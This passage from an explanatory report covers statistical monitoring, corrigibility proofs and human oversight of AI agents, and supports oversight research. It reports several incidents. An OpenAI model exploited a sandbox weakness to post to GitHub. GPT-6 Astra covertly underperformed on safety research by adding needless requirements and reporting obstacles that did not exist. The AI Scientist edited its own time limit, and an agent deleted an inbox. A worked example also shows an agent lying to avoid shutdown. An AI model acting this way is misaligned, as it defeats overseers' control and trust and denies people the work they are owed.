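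A clinic that commits to stopping after a fixed number of orders can use a threshold below 100 dollars. But *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the false-alarm guarantee may fail if monitoring continues beyond that point.

### False alarms against delay

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the agent gets 10% of orders wrong from the start, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by 0.084 per order on average. Reaching 100 dollars takes roughly $\ln(100)/0.084 \approx 55$ orders. Cutting the false-alarm risk from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold to 1,000 dollars and adds about 27 orders.

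The delay is much longer if the agent deteriorates late. After 1,000 normal orders, the gambler typically has less than $10^{-22}$ dollars and needs about 660 bad orders to reach 100 dollars.

The classic remedy is CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In effect, it tops the gambler up to one dollar whenever the money falls below that. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the alarm goes off when the logarithm of the money reaches $\eta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^\eta$, and the delay in detecting a change is roughly $\eta/I$, where $I$ is the logarithm's average growth per observation after the change.

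| Average time to a false alarm, at least | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| 100 orders | 55 orders |
| 10,000 orders | 109 orders |
| 1,000,000 orders | 164 orders |

Doubling the detection delay squares the guaranteed time between false alarms, which is a good tradeoff. But a false alarm is now certain eventually, because the gambler receives money without having to win it.

The gambler can instead keep a guarantee that covers all time by dividing the first dollar among infinitely many bets, one for each order at which the agent might start to deteriorate. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this idea to monitor whether a model's stated probabilities remain accurate. The shares add up to one, so Ville's inequality applies to all the bets together. If the share for a change at order $\tau$ is $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$, the bet on order 1,000 starts with about a millionth of a dollar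 and has to grow 100-million-fold. That takes about 220 orders, compared with 660 for the single bet and 55 for a change at the start.

### Uses with language models

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that operators should monitor deployed models with such alarms to catch abrupt changes in behaviour, for example in what a model refuses to do. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses Ville's inequality to monitor whether a model's error rate has risen above a permitted level.

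Other researchers apply the methods within a single answer or task. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect when a model starts making things up. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. A learned version of CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught, and a simpler detector took 31. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on signals from a running agent and returns the agent to a checkpoint when the alarm goes off.

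*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with a verifier, a model that scores each of an agent's steps but gives no guarantee about errors. The method turns these scores into a bet that the task will fail, and raises an alarm when the bet's value crosses a threshold. In theory the threshold is $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, but the method has to estimate the odds from data. It therefore records the highest value the bet reached in each of a set of successful past runs, and sets the threshold so that few such runs would cross it. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence in the threshold, the method needs at least 59 successful runs. Across six datasets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives tested. On one dataset, stopping runs that looked likely to fail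 preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

The guarantee assumes that tasks end, that someone can label each as a success or failure, and that new tasks resemble the old ones. *Learn then Bet* (2026) likewise uses complete runs to learn when to intervene in an unfinished one. A year of ordering at the clinic has no success or failure label. The clinic could treat each order as a task, but a 5% false-alarm rate would then produce about one false alarm for every 20 good orders, for as long as the agent runs.

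### Five ranked objectives

Monitoring detects problems after they begin. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prove in advance that an agent will be *corrigible*, meaning that it will let people correct it and shut it down. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent or provoke a shutdown, makes sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too, and otherwise pursues its task.

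Nayebi first proves that no single ordinary reward can ensure all this in every environment. The proposed agent instead maximises a weighted sum of five separate objectives. The weights in the table are an invented example that satisfies Nayebi's conditions if the penalty for caution is all or nothing.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
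| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Caution | 0 if other goals remain as achievable as if the agent had done nothing, down to −1 otherwise | 3 |
| Task | The value of the result, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 14 points for deference. The largest possible gains in truthfulness, caution and the task total only $8 + 3 + 2 = 13$, so it waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and avoids side effects. In a single round, the best policy therefore always defers, which the shutdown games in the previous section could not ensure.

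The drawback is that the agent asks about everything, and the result is only as good as the human's answers. In Nayebi's own counterexample, an action is worth −2 and a shutdown −1, but the human approves every request, so a perfectly corrigible agent does as much harm as it can.

### Testing the multi-round theorem

Nayebi extends the result to a game of $T$ rounds in which the agent can also create other agents and its moves affect later rounds. The theorem allows for errors in the learned objectives and in planning, and bounds the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes a high-impact step.

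The proof replaces one unsafe move with waiting and compares the two totals. In that round, waiting gains at least a certain margin, which is $14 - 13 = 1$ in the example. But the change may also affect every later round. If $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task reward, the later rounds can cost up to

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2 B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

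The theorem assumes that the margins for unsafe moves, lies and high-impact steps all exceed $\varepsilon_0$. Nayebi's most recent version, which appeared in workshop proceedings in February 2026, keeps this assumption. In the example, $B_{\max} = 20$ and the smallest margin is 1, so the discount factor $\gamma$ must be below $1/41$.

Other weights help only a little. Call the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, from deference to the task. The margin for high-impact steps is at most $\alpha_4$, and $\alpha_4$ is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$ because the three weights above it are larger. This alone requires $\gamma < 1/9$. Taking all three margins together, $\alpha_4$, $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_2$ must each exceed $\varepsilon_0$, and $\alpha_1$ must exceed $2\varepsilon_0$. So $B_{\max}$ is more than $5\varepsilon_0$, which means that

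$$\gamma < \frac{1}{11}$$

The appendix to the 2025 paper puts the limit as high as $1/3$ and suggests clipping rewards beyond that. But this calculation raises $\alpha_4$ while holding the larger weights fixed, although they have to rise with it. Clipping the task reward can't help, because the limit of $1/11$ applies even if the task reward is always zero.

An agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead. In the example of the clinic's last 1,000 dollars, the lean order that left money for test kits was better only when $\gamma$ was above two thirds.

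The bound also deteriorates quickly with the number of rounds, because it multiplies the errors by

$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, which is slightly higher than the theorem allows, this factor is 111 for three rounds and 111,111 for six. For any $\gamma$ that the theorem allows, it exceeds 133 for three rounds and 177,156 for six. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the margins easier to satisfy but increases the factor. If the objectives and planning are perfect, the bound is zero for any number of rounds, but learned objectives are never perfect.

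The theorem's other two parts are also weak. One concerns a meter that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. Over 100 rounds without a failure, it guarantees only that the meter has at most a 99.6% chance of passing 0.9. The other guarantees that people are better off with the agent than without it, but its condition holds only if the agent always earns the maximum task reward and never makes an error.

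These are limits of the proof, and more patient agents could still turn out to be corrigible. But a patient agent with the example weights can have a reason to lie. Suppose the manager is about to switch it off, and a single lie would change her mind. The agent loses at most 18 points in that round by lying, even if the lie also harms the lower objectives and switch access as much as possible. If it is shut down, it loses the 7 points it would earn for waiting in every later round. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a long deployment ahead, those points add up to as much as 63 after discounting, so the agent would lie in order to go on deferring.

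### No procedure works for every agent

An attacker might also overwrite the agent's objectives, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary agent afterwards. The answer is that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. (This is separate from the undecidability of planning, since the agent's policy is already fixed here.)

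The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program, we can build an agent that runs it step by step, does nothing else while it runs, and disables its own off switch if the program stops. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when the program stops. A checker that could determine, for every agent, whether it ever violates corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

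The only difficulty is confirming that an agent is safe. In a simulated environment, a checker could search through longer and longer possible runs. If the agent can violate corrigibility, the search finds a violation after finitely many steps, because corrigibility in this sense is a safety property. The search can't confirm that an agent will never violate corrigibility, because it would have to go on forever.

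Nayebi lists three ways to proceed: restrict the kinds of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. The paper takes the second approach and checks only a fixed number of steps $H$. A checker can simulate many runs of that length and count the violations in a reasonable time. Nayebi claims that this decides whether the chance of a violation is zero. But the test returns "safe" whenever the estimated chance is below a quarter, so an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would normally pass.

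A stricter statistical test is possible, but its result, like that of any test of a persistent agent, applies only to the memory the agent started with. That memory will have changed after $H$ steps, so the clinic would have to test again and account for errors across an endless series of tests.

### Proofs about particular agents

Undecidability means that no single procedure can give the right answer for every agent. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. For example, a program consisting only of "repeat forever" clearly never stops, even though no program can solve the halting problem.

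Developers can also build software that is easy to reason about. Suppose every payment at the clinic has to pass through a short program that stores the amount spent so far, handles one request at a time, and rejects any payment that would take the total over the annual budget. The total starts at zero, which is within the budget. If it is within the budget before a request, it is still within the budget afterwards, because the program either rejects the payment or has checked that the new total is within the budget. By induction, the agent never overspends, however long it runs and whatever the language model outputs. The risk of overspending doesn't accumulate over time, and the proof doesn't require any understanding of the model.

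Schneider also points out that a program needs no monitor for a rule if someone has proved that the program can't break it. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches such a proof, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

The clinic's proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has no other way to pay and that suppliers charge the price they quoted. It also leaves out many possible failures, since an agent that stays within its budget can still buy the wrong vaccines. "Never buys the wrong vaccine" is a safety property too, but nobody can write a ten-line program that recognises a wrong vaccine.

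Proofs about decision processes have a similar weakness, because they hold for a model that may not match the real system. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) adds an alarm that goes off when the observed behaviour no longer fits the model, and sets a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the clinic had proved that its glove stock rarely runs out as long as at most 5% of deliveries are late, it could use such an alarm to detect when more than 5% are late.

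## Monitoring and human supervision of agents in service

The payment program keeps the clinic's agent within its annual budget, but it can't stop the agent from buying the wrong vaccine or sending a careless email. To catch such mistakes, people or other models have to watch what the agent does. There are four main ways to supervise it:

- *Approval* means that a person or a program allows or refuses a single action before the agent takes it.
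- *Trajectory monitoring* means examining the whole sequence of observations and actions while the agent works, with the power to pause it.
- *Audit* means reconstructing afterwards what the agent did and why.
- *Steering* means setting or changing the agent's instructions and limits, either before a job or during it.

### Twelve small orders

Suppose the manager tells the agent to spend at most 2,000 dollars on gloves and dressings between April and June, and to ask before placing any order above 300 dollars. The agent then places two 190-dollar orders a week for six weeks, each for something that is running low, and spends 2,280 dollars in total. The payment program rejects none of the orders because the clinic is still well within its annual budget.

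None of these orders needed approval. If every order did, the manager would receive twelve reasonable requests for 190 dollars each, and she would notice the problem only if she kept count or each request showed the running total.

A monitor that adds up the orders would pause the agent at the eleventh, which brings the total to $2,090. But the agent probably places each order in a separate run, so this monitor, like the one for patients' records, has to keep data from earlier runs.

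An audit in July would certainly find the overspending, but the nurses would have opened the boxes by then. If the manager knew about the problem in early May, she could also steer the agent by telling it to combine its orders.

The methods compare differently when the harm comes from a single action, such as an email telling a supplier the most the clinic would pay.

| Method | Small orders that exceed the limit together | One email that reveals the clinic's top price |
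| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Catches them only if requests show the running total | Catches it if the manager reads the email first |
| Trajectory monitoring | Catches them if the record includes earlier runs | Catches it only if the monitor can hold the email back |
| Audit | Finds them after the money is gone | Finds it after the supplier has read it |
| Steering | Prevents them if the agent follows the limit | Prevents it if someone thought to forbid it |

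### How people handle approval requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

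Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a change in how they supervise agents. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

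Claude Code also stops on its own initiative. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a month takes about eight irreversible actions. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test and correct work before releasing it. The rate for the clinic's agent is probably higher, since it mostly writes to suppliers and places orders.

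People seem to read requests less carefully as they approve more of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

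The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic check, in which a separate model classifies each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 and still let 110 through. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

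Anthropic sells the product that includes the automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. The article also doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands. In a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the check still misses 11% of dangerous ones. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of how well the check resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

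Data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This limit matters because small risks add up over repeated attempts. If a check caught 89% of dangerous actions and its misses were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through about 30% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 90% of the time.

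### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a very persistent model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. The behavior appeared during limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff. The model could work alone for long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

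Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off such sites, then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on the method. In another case, steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome that OpenAI would not have approved.

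OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI found that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in actual use.
2. It trained the model to retain instructions, because its models had become worse at remembering them in long runs.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
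4. It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. It published neither the catch rate nor the number of situations. Even if the safeguards had caught all of 20 serious cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence).

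The replay also used only failures OpenAI already knew about, and a monitor that catches those may still miss new ones. The model did not always attempt the same unwanted action again, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation exactly.

Some of the low-severity judgements are debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but the same command could cause harm elsewhere.

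OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the company would learn of many such cases only through its own monitoring. It made the safeguards deliberately cautious at first and is now adjusting them to interrupt less often. It has not published a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how much harmless work the extra caution interrupted.

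### Work that an agent quietly leaves undone

A monitor that looks for forbidden actions may miss an agent that does less than it could. OpenAI reported such a failure in November 2026, in a report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary requirements to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

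OpenAI then compared matched programming tasks. According to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code was technically identical, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting each task as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

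OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives the model did not write down. When developers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by 50%.

IT之家 also reports that one researcher's project had made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model. Comparing the two models revealed a problem that the researcher had missed when reading the first model's actions. The clinic could have a similar problem if its agent barely looked for a cheaper vaccine supplier and then reported that none existed. Every step in the record would be permissible, so the manager would have no reason to intervene. She could detect the problem by occasionally asking a nurse, or an agent built on another company's model, to look for quotes for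 the same item.

### What supervisors need

Passi and Singh (2026) studied what people need to supervise agents. Their report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and then examined the results and logs.

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Supervisors need *knowledge* of what the system can do and how it fails, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over what it may do, and timely *intervention* when it goes wrong. The first three make intervention useful, but Passi and Singh find that products mostly emphasise intervention, partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than an understandable account of the agent's work.

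For example, the clinic's manager may get a message on her phone that reads "Order gloves for 190 dollars?" with buttons to approve or decline. She can intervene, but the message does not show the other orders, and she may not know that the agent's stock count is a week old. She also can't use the buttons to set a limit for the whole quarter.

Passi and Singh also describe three practices: auditing after the work, monitoring during it, and steering, by which they mean only the instructions and limits that people set beforehand.

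In their example of auditing, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated the average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result was close enough to pass the test, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The clinic's agent would make a similar mistake if it counted the gloves in one treatment room and multiplied by three, which might give the right total this week but the wrong one next week.

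Auditing agents' steps takes time. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. The agents' own summaries of their reasoning can't replace an audit, because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

People who monitor an agent live have to understand the same material while it changes. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing supervisors a few informative signals rather than everything. One scientist used a graph of the movement of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the lines did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The clinic could plot the number of bandages ordered and the number used as two lines, which would drift apart if the pack size was wrong.

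A graph can also look right when the analysis is wrong. The scientist warned, for example, that an agent could shift every label by one video frame because one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

Steering requires people to anticipate problems. An agent given little guidance has to guess what they want, but if they spell out every detail, they do much of the work themselves. The laboratory debated how much to specify. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a short one, but used more tokens.

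Most of the report's detailed evidence comes from one laboratory, so it shows what failures can look like but not how common they are. Its argument about responsibility is more general. Passi and Singh warn that a person nominally in charge can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials and inspect its records, and to give those people enough time and training. At the clinic, this would include deciding who supervises the agent when the manager is on holiday.

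### Permissions, spending limits and reviews

The clinic can also build limits into the agent's tools, so that safety doesn't depend on the manager's attention or the agent's memory. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to ask before acting. This worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. If the email service had required her confirmation before deleting messages, it would have blocked the deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

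An agent may also change a limit that it is able to edit. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a 2024 research system by Sakana AI. When its experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. The clinic's spending limits should therefore be set in the payment program, where the agent can't edit them.

**Spending limits.** A limit per order does not prevent many small orders, so the clinic also needs a limit on total spending. The payment program should count an order when the agent places it, not when the invoice arrives, and any helper agents should share the same limit. The limit should apply to any seven consecutive days rather than to a calendar week, because a calendar-week limit of 500 dollars would let an agent spend 500 dollars on Sunday and another 500 on Monday.

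**Permissions that expire.** If nobody renews a permission before it expires, the agent loses access, so forgetting to renew it causes delay instead of continued spending. Suppose the agent may spend $800 a month on dressings, and someone examines the orders before renewing the permission every three months. The agent can spend at most $2,400 between reviews. Monthly renewals would reduce this to $800, but with 20 such permissions the manager would receive 240 renewal requests a year and might start approving them without reading them.

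Expiry would also limit the effect of permissions that people grant out of impatience. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A "don't ask again" setting could expire after a month.

**Staged autonomy.** The clinic can give the agent more freedom as evidence of its reliability accumulates. At first the manager might approve every order. Later, routine orders could go ahead without her approval and appear in a weekly list for her to see, while orders from new suppliers would still need approval. If she checks 100 orders thoroughly and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. With 300 error-free orders, that upper limit falls to 1%.

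As with any test of a persistent agent, this evidence may not hold once conditions change, as Yue found when her agent moved to a real inbox. The clinic should therefore return to an earlier stage when it changes the model, gives the agent new tools or substantially changes its memory. Some actions, such as cancelling vaccines, may never leave the first stage. A consultant whom Goldman interviewed similarly recommends deciding in advance which tasks to delegate fully, which to review quickly and which to leave to people.

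**Scheduled reviews.** Reviews at fixed times can find problems that set off no alarm. Suppose the agent makes 50 decisions a week and the manager examines five at random. If a bad habit affects 10% of decisions, her chance of seeing an example is about 41% in the first week and 88% within four weeks. A single bad decision has only a 10% chance of being in that week's sample. Random review is good for finding repeated faults, but the clinic needs approval or hard limits for actions that could do serious damage the first time they go wrong.

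**Built-in controls in consumer agents.** Meta's Muse asks for approval, and according to Shivam, a system called Sentinel also monitors its behaviour and users decide which applications it can access and with what permissions. Google's Gemini Spark asks for confirmation before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. Shivam gives no figures for how often these controls catch a mistake. Spark's rule suits someone who buys a few things a week, but the clinic's manager would receive a request for almost everything the agent does.

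### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as selecting job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The clinic's ordering agent probably doesn't qualify, but an agent that decided which emergency patients to treat first would.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

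- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

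Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action, so it allows the approach Anthropic recommends, which is to judge whether people can monitor and intervene effectively instead of prescribing a procedure. Anthropic argues that mandatory approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its experiment on approval fatigue supports it.

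These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delays them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of product law. Systems in service before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that behaves differently only because its memory has grown might not meet that condition. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

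The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding human oversight, since oversight is one of the duties that come with the class. The guidelines also call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole.

Making people aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of a system and the context in which people use it. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still approve a request too readily after just answering 50 others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also mentions the risk that agents learn to evade human oversight through reinforcement learning.

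### Can human review keep pace?

People may be unable to supervise agents in service effectively, partly because there is too much to review. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when almost everything they check is fine.

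The alternative is selective escalation, in which software handles routine actions and sends only doubtful or serious ones to a person. People reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they engage when a request deserves thought. But a separate calculation suggests that reducing the number of requests isn't enough.

Suppose the clinic's agent proposes 2,500 orders a year and 25 of them are bad. If the manager reviews them all and catches 5% of the bad ones, as a tired tester does, she stops about one. Now suppose an automatic check flags 89% of the bad orders, as in Anthropic's experiment, and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones (an invented figure). The manager then reviews only the flagged orders, about 146 a year or three a week, of which 22 are bad. If she catches 17% of those, as a fresh tester does, she stops about four and approves the other 18.

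The clinic could let the check block all 146 orders without asking her. That would stop 22 bad orders but also 124 good ones, possibly including one for an urgent vaccine. It would be better to let her judge each case, with information such as the reason for the flag, the running total and the agent's evidence. The testers in the experiment saw only one command at a time, so someone with better information might do better than their 17%, though nobody has shown by how much.

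Selective escalation also catches only problems that the check can recognise. In this example, three bad orders never reach the manager, and an agent that does too little may never be flagged. It is therefore worth also reviewing a random sample, chosen independently of the check, even if it rarely finds anything. For risks that a program can measure, such as spending, a firm limit is more dependable than escalation or sampling.

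On balance, the evidence favours selective escalation over approval of every action, as long as the clinic also uses such limits and samples. The manager could also review a short purchasing plan every Monday, with the quarter's total at the top, instead of approving each order. In the sixth week, the plan would have included two small orders that raised spending on gloves and dressings from 1,900 dollars to 2,280.
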